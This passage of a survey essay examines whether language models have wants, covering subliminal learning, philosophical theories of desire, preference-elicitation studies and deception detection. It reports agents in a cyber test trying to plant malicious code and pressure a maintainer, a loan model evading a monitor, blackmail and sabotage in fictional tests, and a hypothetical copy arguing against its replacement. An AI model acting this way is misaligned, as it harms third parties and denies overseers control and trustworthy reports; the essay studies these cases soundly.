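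*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) adds that the lists contain more information than they appear to. The teacher in this paper is the original model plus a hidden instruction. If we keep the original weights and try other instructions, the expected loss on the lists is again a constant plus a divergence from the teacher, so no instruction does better than the hidden one. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every other instruction does worse. In their experiments, the average loss was 0.410 with the hidden instruction and 0.516 with the model's default one. They then searched for an instruction that would lower the loss, without knowing the hidden one. The instructions they found named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, and one described an assistant with "a profound love for cats."

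The proof compares one network under different instructions, and only one of that small set of candidates fits the number lists. Many other possible systems would continue the lists exactly as the teacher does without caring about cats. The proof therefore does not show that, in general, matching a target on a narrow range of inputs will reproduce its wants.

Experiments with different networks support this reading. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many student models on lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose lists came from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting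 weights and their training text came in a different order, 19% of students had a stronger preference than any control, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. So a preference can pass between different networks, but only weakly in most cases. The student's preference depends on its starting weights as well as on the behavior it copies.

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the transfer of the preference depended on the order of the numbers. They recorded only how often the teacher began a list with each number, then drew new numbers at random with those frequencies. Students trained on these new lists still acquired 40–92% of the preference in one family of models and 5–36% in another. For some models, then, the teacher's slight bias toward certain numbers is enough to transmit much of the preference.

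Nief and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest for add-ons of medium size and vanished when all the weights could change. But Feng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each size and found that the smallest add-ons transferred the preference best. They also found that training all the weights can transfer it, given far more data, and Tang and colleagues did this in a small model too. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the effect in models that handle images, where it also grows with the amount of data. Preferences for animals are harmless, but *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) studies how misaligned behavior can pass through data that looks equally innocent.

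It is less clear that the student has any *desire* concerning cats. It can say that cats are its favorite animal without being disposed to bring about anything for cats. The preference can also depend on how the conversation starts. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, always with an opening instruction that called the student Qwen. After training, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when given the same instruction, 20% when the instruction called it ChatGPT, and 13% when there was no instruction, compared with 9% before training. The weights were the same each time, so it is hard to say whether the student loves wolves without first deciding what counts as "the student".

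### The weights, the conversation or the character

One set of weights has one policy, which covers every conversation it could have. Each conversation, once it has a history $h$, has a policy of its own for whatever comes next:

$$\pi_h(h')=\pi(hh').$$

If the weights' policy fully matches a target's, the two match in every conversation. A match in some conversations doesn't imply a full match, because a model could behave like the overseer whenever a conversation opens with a code change and nothing like her otherwise.

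This difference matters a great deal for models trained on many people's text. Suppose the company has files of reviews from two engineers, each responsible for half the files. One rejects 90% of borderline changes and the other rejects 10%. A model that matched these files perfectly would reject the first borderline change in a new file 50% of the time, which neither engineer would do. After one rejection, the file is 90% likely to belong to the strict engineer, so the model rejects the next borderline change with probability

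$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82.$$

After two rejections, the figure is 0.89. The weights therefore match a mixture of the two engineers, while the model's behavior in a long enough conversation closely matches one of them. This closer match can arise by chance, because the model's own first verdict becomes part of the history. The argument from full match therefore doesn't support attributing a single engineer's wants to the weights, but it may support attributing the strict engineer's wants to the model within a long enough conversation.

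The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the thing a user talks to is bound to the conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains why Chalmers rejects other candidates. He rejects the weights because they are only numbers, which do nothing until a machine runs them. He rejects a particular machine because it serves many conversations at once and one conversation can move between machines. He also rejects a running copy of the model spread over several machines, because a company can switch to another model mid-conversation without seeming to destroy whatever the user was talking to. Chalmers settles on a *thread*, a series of machine steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the previous one. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains his comparison with an online shopping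 cart, which also runs on many machines around the world but is still a real thing that customers can fill and empty. The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees and thinks the persisting conversation partner is an illusion.

Congdon objects that engineers could alternate between two models from one token to the next, and expects the text would still make sense. A thread would then have no stable model behind it. This is not a problem for an interpretivist who looks only at policies. If both models fully match the overseer, so does the alternating system, and on this view it wants what she wants.

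Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation is a separate agent. Goldstein thinks it is a mistake to look for a single set of wants for the model as a whole. This fits the wolf experiment. On this view, the agents in conversations with one opening favor wolves, the agents in conversations with another mostly don't, and there is no further fact about what the weights want.

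Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, describes a chatbot as playing a role. If a user asks it to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it may have no object in mind. When it finally names the object, rerunning that answer several times can produce a teapot, a bicycle and a lamp, all of which fit its earlier answers. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he asks what selfhood could amount to for such a system and arrives at something like emptiness in the Buddhist sense. On this approach, a model that imitates the overseer plays a character who wants secure software, and the want belongs to that character, as Hamlet's wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. Other philosophers reply that the characters are real and do have wants, because their earlier states cause their later ones much as ours do.

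The twenty-questions example is awkward for premise 2. Suppose the overseer plays the game and secretly picks a teapot. To someone who sees only the text, the chance that she will say "teapot" at the end depends on how often she picks teapots and on her answers so far. A model that picks nothing until the last moment could have the same chance of saying "teapot" after every possible history. Their policies would be identical, even though only the overseer had a teapot in mind all along. If players with the same policy can differ in what they have in mind, they might also differ in what they want. A defender of premise 2 could answer that a choice of object is a passing thought, while a want has to show up across many situations.

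### Wants that refer to oneself

Even if the match is complete and both premises hold, the conclusion that the copy "wants what the target wants" is ambiguous. The overseer wants secure software, but she also wants lunch, and she might write, "I'm starving, let's finish this later." The copy would write the same thing. It could want lunch for itself, want the overseer to have lunch, or just want to write what she would write.

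Lewis thought that a want like this is a want to *be* a certain way. The overseer wants to be someone who has lunch. If her copy wants this too, they share a want in one sense but have different aims. Where $F$ is "has lunch", the overseer wants $F(\text{overseer})$ and the copy wants $F(\text{copy})$. The argument from full match can show at most that $F$ is the same for both.

A charitable interpreter would hesitate to say that a neural network wants lunch, since it can't eat. Other personal wants carry over more easily. Suppose the company announces that it will replace the reviewer next week. The overseer likes her work, so she would argue for staying on, and her copy would produce the same arguments. If she wants to keep her job, then on this reading the copy wants to keep *its* place. She doesn't want the copy to keep its place, and she might well be the one trying to replace it. Copying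 a decent person perfectly could therefore give a system an aim that the person would oppose. Wanting software to be secure doesn't carry this risk, because that want doesn't refer to whoever has it.

A full match also has odd implications for what the copy believes about itself. If someone told the overseer that she was a neural network, she would take it as a joke and say so, and a copy that fully matches her would give the same answer. The interpretation "believes she is human" fits both policies, but the copy's belief would be false. An interpreter who can see where the answers come from must conclude either that the copy is badly mistaken about what it is or that it knows and is pretending to be human. Companies that train a chatbot to say that it is an AI have deliberately given up a full match with the people whose text it learned from.

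### Do these views grant wants too easily?

All of this assumes that a language model can have wants. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it can, starting from the opposing view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. They argue that this view can account for new sentences, since these may inherit their meaning from human text. New names are harder to account for. Suppose the code-review model finds a flaw that nobody has noticed, calls it "the Tuesday bug", and goes on using the name. Nobody had called the flaw that before, so the name's connection to it can't come from the training text. We could explain the connection if the model intended to refer to the flaw, and an interpretivist can accept that it did. A defender of the library view might answer that the programmers who read the review attach the name to the flaw.

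Goldstein and Lederman compare desires to tectonic plates. Plates exist because they are part of the best theory of the geological data, and nobody says that the Earth's crust merely behaves *as if* it had them. On their view, the data of psychology is behavior, and desires likewise exist if they are part of the best theory of that behavior.

The usual objection is that this standard is much too easy to meet. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that, from the intentional stance, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and a robot vacuum wants to find the dust in an apartment. Such explanations may be coherent but wrong about the machine, since Deep Blue may be processing data about positions without pondering any moves. DeVita also worries that words like "want" suggest that an AI system has the psychology of a living thing.

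Chalmers avoids the objection by changing what he claims. In a passage that Congdon quotes, he says that a system has a *quasi-desire* for something if its behavior is interpretable, on an appropriate scheme, as desiring it. Interpretivists say the same thing about desire, word for word, but they offer it as a theory of what desire is, while Chalmers uses it to define a new term and leaves open whether quasi-desires are desires. He readily agrees that it takes little to have a quasi-desire. A robot vacuum with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the apartment, and this need not involve any mental state. The term is still useful, because a model that quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that a certain answer would help will tend to give that answer.

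DeVita replies that explanations in these terms are hollow, "psychological in name only", and may miss whatever unusual states an AI system does have. DeVita proposes replacing desire with a state in which the system finds the information relevant to a query, ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal, and returns the best. The same problem remains, because this proposal doesn't explain what makes secure software, rather than the overseer's own words, the goal of the ranking.

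Congdon objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to learn about the user. Congdon thinks that the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model is more than one of degree. Interpretivists can reasonably reply that the difference may be one of degree but is enormous. Someone who predicted ELIZA's replies by treating it as curious would often be wrong, because a curious listener doesn't ask a question that the user has just answered, while a short list of rules about keywords would predict every reply. No such list predicts the overseer's reviews, or those of a copy that fully matches her, so attributing wants to the copy adds about as much as attributing them to her.

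Congdon also points out that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a chatbot's apparent values, which makes quasi-desires look more like predictions of behavior in a particular context than like a psychology. Chalmers thinks a consistent core of behavior is enough for us to attribute quasi-desires to a system, and whether current models have such a core is an empirical question.

For quasi-desires, premise 4 is true by definition. So if the appropriate scheme uses only behavior, a full match guarantees that the copy has all the overseer's quasi-desires. Even a philosopher who thinks the model has no wants can agree. But this conclusion adds no predictions, because anyone who knows that the two policies are identical already knows that the copy will act as the overseer would in every situation. A claim about real desires could support further predictions, for instance about what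 the copy would do after an engineer altered its weights, but critics of premise 2 expect the claim to fail in such cases.

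## What do tests find when they read wants from current language models?

On theories that tie wants to behavior, a model has wants only if its behavior has a stable pattern. If its choices changed with every small change in punctuation, no set of desires would predict them much better than chance. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how consistently language models choose, and whether those choices fit what the models do elsewhere.

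### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they repeated each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each event $x$ has an average utility $\mu(x)$ and some random variation $\sigma(x)$. Let $d=\mu(x)-\mu(y)$ be the gap between the averages of two events, and let $s=\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}$ be their combined variation. The language model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

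$$\Phi(d/s),$$

in which $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution. If $s$ is 1 and the averages differ by 1, the language model picks the better event 84% of the time. If they differ by 2, it does so 98% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

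Some of the utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to how much GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued saving different numbers of lives in each country. For $N$ lives in country $X$, the curve is

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X,$$

so each doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of utility. Comparing the curves for two countries gives an exchange rate, and GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones.

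### What happens when the model can decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a scale with no midpoint, and its answers again favored some countries over others. When they added a midpoint that meant "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. They concluded that models largely construct such answers in response to how they are asked.

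One explanation is that the forced answers only break ties. A guest who doesn't mind whether she gets tea or coffee may still say "tea" if the host insists. But a tie-breaker should stop mattering once one option is clearly better, and the ten-to-one exchange rate suggests that GPT-4o kept favoring some countries even when the alternative saved more people. Another explanation is that developers trained GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, and the neutral option prompts that answer. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. An interpreter who knows the full policy has to make sense of both kinds of answer and can't assume that the forced choices reveal what the model wants.

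The order of the options raises a similar problem. GPT-4o answered "A" when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and still answered "A" after the researchers swapped them. With $10,000 it took the money in either order, and with $1,000 it took the car. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When they treated these answers as 50–50, their utilities better predicted choices left out of the fitting. Their argument is good, and in making it they apply the principle of charity by treating an apparent bias as a sensible way to answer an awkward question.

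Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In another experiment, models rated pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. Some of the results changed substantially when the researchers asked the models for reasons before the rating, or told them that they were a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The changes of role are weaker evidence of instability, since a hiring manager and an applicant might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

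Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabeled the options. The two sets of results are compatible, because a list that includes both an asteroid disaster and a free kayak will keep roughly the same order however one asks, even if many close comparisons change. So there is better evidence for broad preferences in these models than for fine-grained ones, and the choice between "wants secure software" and "wants to write what the overseer would write" may be fine-grained.

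### One ordering or several?

A model might also have several consistent sets of preferences. Suppose that in each conversation it uses one of three rankings, each a third of the time: $A,B,C$, or $B,C,A$, or $C,A,B$. It then prefers $A$ to $B$ in two-thirds of conversations, $B$ to $C$ in two-thirds, and $C$ to $A$ in two-thirds. Its overall preferences form a cycle, as those of a group of voters can, although its preferences within each conversation are consistent.

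Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this in seven models whose weights anyone can download. The models compared jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The researchers tested a condition that a single ranking should satisfy if every item has the same kind of random noise. When a model chooses $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$ at least half the time,

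$$p_{ik}\ \ge\ \max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}).$$

The models violated this condition far more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed.

Violations of this condition don't by themselves refute the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because their formula lets each item have its own amount of noise. Suppose three items have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only the third is very noisy, with a $\sigma$ of 10. The first beats the second almost every time, but beats the third only 58% of the time. But Chawla and colleagues also found true cycles, which the formula can't produce. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

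A mixture of several rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues measured how many rankings a model used by computing an effective number from the rankings' weights. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4. On the runaway-car questions, the number was 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although the method becomes less reliable at about five. For jokes, Gemma's number was 3.1.

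Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model is like a parliament, because it learned from millions of authors with incompatible values. Such a model would resemble the one trained on two engineers' files, whose weights matched a mixture of the two. However, about two or more rankings were also needed to describe how four of the seven models judged city populations. A city's population doesn't depend on anyone's values, so at least some of the extra rankings must come from something other than conflicting wants, such as patchy knowledge. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave *as if* they had several rankings.

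### When the choice has consequences

Nothing follows from a model's answer when it only tells a researcher what it would like. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. The models were generally more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, even when both kinds of task required the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models.

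In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them most preferred a set of questions designed to elicit what models write when they can write anything, which was mostly contemplative essays. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. In the pooled results, having an unwelcome honest answer lowered a question's score by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which reduces the odds that a model chooses it by a factor of about six. More capable models again had fewer cycles in their preferences. But when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favored whichever option came first or second, this trend became weaker for the questions and was no longer statistically significant for a set of professional tasks.

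Wang and colleagues treat preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, so on a simple dispositional account these results are direct evidence of wants. They argue that training doesn't easily explain many of the preferences, since companies train models to be helpful and people often want help with tedious work. Imitation could explain some of them. The people who wrote the training text presumably found sorting words dull too, and a model that learned to write like them might have picked up their dislike. Comparing the models with versions trained only to predict text would help test this, but Wang and colleagues didn't have access to any. The most capable models they tested were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

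A person who wants something usually makes an effort to get it. To test whether models do too, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice method on seven models. The resulting utilities correctly predicted 94% of new choices. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on software failures for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing whether each was written for a high-ranked or low-ranked outcome.

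| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging to make an effort or no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when someone urged them to, but the prospect of an outcome they had ranked highly made no detectable difference. This is awkward for the view that the fitted utilities are desires, because on a dispositional account, a desire for an outcome should dispose the models to use an obvious means to it.

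There are two objections to this conclusion. A model might prefer that some sponsors succeed and still work equally well for all of them, as a conscientious translator does for her clients. It might also not believe that the sponsor is real. But the models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, which suggests that they took the stated consequences into account to some degree. They may have a want, or a trained reflex, about harm but nothing comparable about, say, which country's citizens a charity saves.

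*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger comparison of this kind. It checks whether the preferences a model shows in fifteen tests based on economists' choice experiments match those it shows in strategic games. To interpret the choices, it assumes that a model usually favors options with more utility but sometimes picks at random. For example, a model that picks at random between two options 10% of the time will choose even a vastly better option only 95% of the time. The assumption is sensible, but it is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the choices alone can't show that it is right.

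### Do models use the abilities they have?

An observer who sees a model fail at a task can't immediately tell whether it wasn't trying or wasn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring the model's abilities first. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

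where $R_\pi$ is how well the model does, $R_{\text{random}}$ is how well random actions do, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is how well a system with *the model's own abilities* would do if it used them fully. Unlike the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, this one doesn't lower a model's score for lacking skill.

In one goal-directedness task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement has a typical error of 0.8 cm, while the average of sixteen has a typical error of 0.2 cm. With four blocks to choose from, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model's measurements, when measuring is its only task, are accurate enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, which is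 1.8 cm above the random average. If its actual towers average 16.2 cm, only 1.2 cm above it, its goal-directedness is $1.2/1.8$, or about 0.67.

Every model tested took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and then started building. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Models ranked fairly similarly across tasks, and the ranking mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

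We can't tell from a low score what the model wanted. It may have wanted a tall tower only weakly, or it may have wanted to finish quickly, since developers sometimes train models to keep their answers short. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. Their scores are also a poor guide to current models, because the study tested models from early 2025 and left out those that reason at length before answering. It excluded these because they kept inventing the environment's responses.

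Goldstein and Levinstein consider newer evidence of this kind and ask whether language models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They reject the objection that a system can't act if it only produces text, since people do a great deal through text alone. They also mention experiments in which models changed their strategy in bargaining games after playing the other side. Coding agents are stronger evidence. They break a large job into parts, run tests, and change their plans when something fails, so it is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work.

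They raise three difficulties with this. Users set an agent's goals, the agent usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training seems to produce a patchwork of habits rather than a unified set of aims. The first two seem weak. An employee can want a project to succeed because her manager assigned it, and a man who loses his memory every night still wants breakfast. The third is more serious, because a set of unrelated habits may contain no pattern for an interpreter to find. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it remains open whether language models have the right dispositions, and they regard the models' sensitivity to small changes in a prompt as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that the models have beliefs and desires.

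### Two unknowns at once

Even when a model behaves coherently, an interpreter has to decide how much of its behavior to explain by beliefs and how much by desires. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why this is harder for language models than for animals. They want to know when a model is engaging in *strategic deception*, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. That depends on what the model believes and wants.

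Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter can test this by having the owner act skeptical. If the dog keeps whining the same way, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

Such experiments work because we already know roughly what a dog wants. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two lets us guess the third. Animals generally want to eat, mate, win fights and escape from danger. If a hungry dog heads for an unattended plate, we can conclude that it believes the plate has food on it. With a language model, we often know only the actions. Smith and colleagues compare saying that every model wants to reduce its training loss to saying that every animal wants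 to spread its genes. This may be true in some abstract sense, but animals don't think about their genes when they decide what to do.

This is the problem with two unknowns that Davidson took from Ramsey. Ramsey's solution, a series of carefully chosen bets, may not work for a language model because it requires the subject's beliefs to stay the same from one bet to the next. A model learns about each bet from a prompt, and the prompt may change what it believes or lead it to play a character who believes something else. If a researcher tells a model that nobody is watching and it then behaves badly, the researcher may have uncovered a hidden want or just started a story in which the AI behaves badly.

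Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarized each application and another decided on it. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalize. The model may have planned to mislead the monitor, or it may have formed a habit of writing harshly about some applicants with no thought of the monitor, and the summaries would look the same in either case.

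In a conversation there is also little difference between what a model says and what it does. When a person says one thing and does another, we usually learn more from what they do. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement should count. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that can act, because their actions might contradict their words.

### Saying that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

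An example of this came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI with their usual safeguards off. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that some agents tried to add malicious code to a real software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm to anyone.

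In October 2026, the institute published an investigation in which it replayed the scenario with one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. When the investigators asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. It still attacked in the replays, and telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce how often it attacked.

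The theories of desire interpret such a system differently:

| View | A natural interpretation of the model |
| --- | --- |
| Dennett | It believes that the attack is harmful but wants to complete the task more, if this predicts both its words and its actions. |
| Davidson | Its mind is partly divided, as in people who act against their own judgment, or it doesn't mean by "harmful" what we mean. |
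| Lewis | It believes that the attack is harmful and gives harm little weight, unless it had a reason to answer insincerely. |
| Narrow dispositional account | It wants to complete the task. Its answer shows mainly what it is disposed to say. |
| Broad dispositional account | It wants to avoid harm in some respects and not in others, and there may be no further fact about what it really wants. |
| A separate agent in each conversation | One agent disapproved of the attack and another carried it out, so neither was inconsistent. |

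Calling an act harmful doesn't show how much one cares about the harm. Suppose completing the task is worth 1 unit to the model, and the attack has a probability $p$ of doing someone harm of size $H$. If the model gives other people's harm a weight of $w$, it attacks when

$$1 > w\,p\,H.$$

The investigators could learn about $p$ and $H$ by asking the model questions, but its actions also depend on $w$. Telling the model that the target was a real person should have raised $p$, and if $w$ were large, attacks should then have become less frequent. They didn't. This raises the attribution problem again, in a case where the answer matters a great deal. In that situation, $w$ may have been close to zero, the model may not have believed the message, so $p$ never rose, or it may have been following a habit in which harm played no part.

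If a model's answers about harm predict so little about what it does as an agent, its answers about kayaks and poverty in the forced-choice experiments may not predict much either. An interpretivist can consider both answers and actions, because a policy includes both. But someone deciding whether to let the model run unsupervised should give far more weight to the actions.

### Does it help to look inside?

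If behavior leaves both beliefs and desires uncertain, researchers might try to read them from the model's computations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term goal for such work. A thought logger would keep a running record of a system's attitudes, including its beliefs, its goals and how likely it considers various things. For the code-review model, an entry might read "believes that this change exposes the password file; wants the software to be secure; decides to reject." If it instead read "believes that the overseer would reject this; wants to write what she would write," we would have a reason to prefer the other description, even if the review were the same.

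Researchers can train a *probe*, a small program, to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an event's utility from a model's activity while it processed a description of the event. In larger models, these predictions were nearly as good as the utilities they had fitted to the model's choices. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)* uses probes to estimate where an agent believes it is and which steps it plans to take, then checks whether its actions make sense given that belief and plan. This can help to distinguish a missing goal from a mistaken belief, because an agent that walks away from its target may not care about reaching it or may be wrong about the layout.

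It is much harder to tell what attitude a model has toward something it represents. Activity that stands for a break-in could occur because the model wants one, fears one, or is reading about one. To find out which, researchers have to see how the activity affects what the model does. Friedman and Duede argued in 2026 that methods for looking inside a model need evidence of its behavior across varied settings. The utility probes, for example, predict which event a model will choose on a questionnaire, but that doesn't show that they have found its desires. Zhou and Ackerman's models didn't work harder for the events they had chosen. If the same is true of the models that Mazeika and colleagues probed, the probes have found the activity that produces answers to questionnaires, and only further tests of behavior could show whether that activity affects anything else the model does.

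Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about detecting deception. To test a detector, researchers need confirmed examples of strategic deception, and they can't confirm one without knowing what the model believed and wanted. Suppose they train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. A probe might identify these answers perfectly and still miss a deliberate lie, because the model may be reacting to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. Training a model to have a known hidden objective doesn't fully solve the problem, since researchers must still show that the training produced that objective and not a simpler habit.

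A want might also not correspond to any single internal state that a log could record. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often wins by moving one piece out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect this trick, but the program may contain nothing that represents it, because it finds each such move through a new search of possible positions. Dennett would say that the pattern is still real. If wants can be like this, an accurate log of internal states could still omit some wants.

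Internal evidence can still be useful. Goldstein and Levinstein expect that it will be easier to decide whether models have beliefs and desires on theories that require internal representations, because researchers can examine every part of a network but not every part of a brain. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is also a simple kind of thought log. Smith and colleagues thought that models in 2025 could rarely carry out a complicated deception without writing down the plan, but they warned that this might not last.

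In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic said the company's interpretability team had found it difficult to explain completely how a model works and was moving toward safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, the closest existing technique to thought logging, had gone better. Anthropic was already using monitors based on such tools, but the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

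## Why do critics think behavior is not enough for safety?

Before a company lets the code-review model approve changes without supervision, it needs to know what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. Critics argue that behavioral theories of desire are little help with this, even if they are true. The critics have four main objections. Some of the evidence for these objections might show that the theories are false, but most of it shows only that we shouldn't infer what a model wants from a limited sample of its behavior, and defenders of the theories can accept that.

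### A sample of the policy

Dennett and the narrow dispositionalists define a model's wants by how it would respond to every possible input, but testers see only a few thousand responses. Critics object that nobody can collect all the responses, so these theories give a safety team no way to check what a model wants.

A sample of behavior can mislead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train bad behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. In fictional tests where the model could further its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI assistant faced similar dilemmas and resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about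 the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much of this data.

By that measure the problem was nearly solved, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. In another dataset, the assistant advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model trained on it did best overall in the audits.

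This result counts against inferring what a model wants from a good test score, but not against the theory, because the audits measure behavior too. An interpreter who knew the model's whole policy would have known how it acts outside the test.

In the experiment, the assistant made the right choice in every transcript of both test-like sets, but training on the set with better reasoning reduced misbehavior far more. This suggests that a model trained to imitate only the overseer's verdicts might pick up less of her concern for security than one also trained on her explanations.

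Testers also keep finding new failures. A year after Anthropic first reported the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of misbehavior by leading models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In a 2026 post about automating alignment research, Anthropic calls such evaluations "only proxies for real-world misalignment."

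A defender can reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. A coin is fair if it tends to land heads half the time over all possible tosses. Nobody can make them all, but a thousand tosses are still good evidence. However, coin tosses are much alike, while the inputs that matter most for safety may be quite unlike the ones tested. How much a sample shows depends on how the system generalizes from the cases it has been given.

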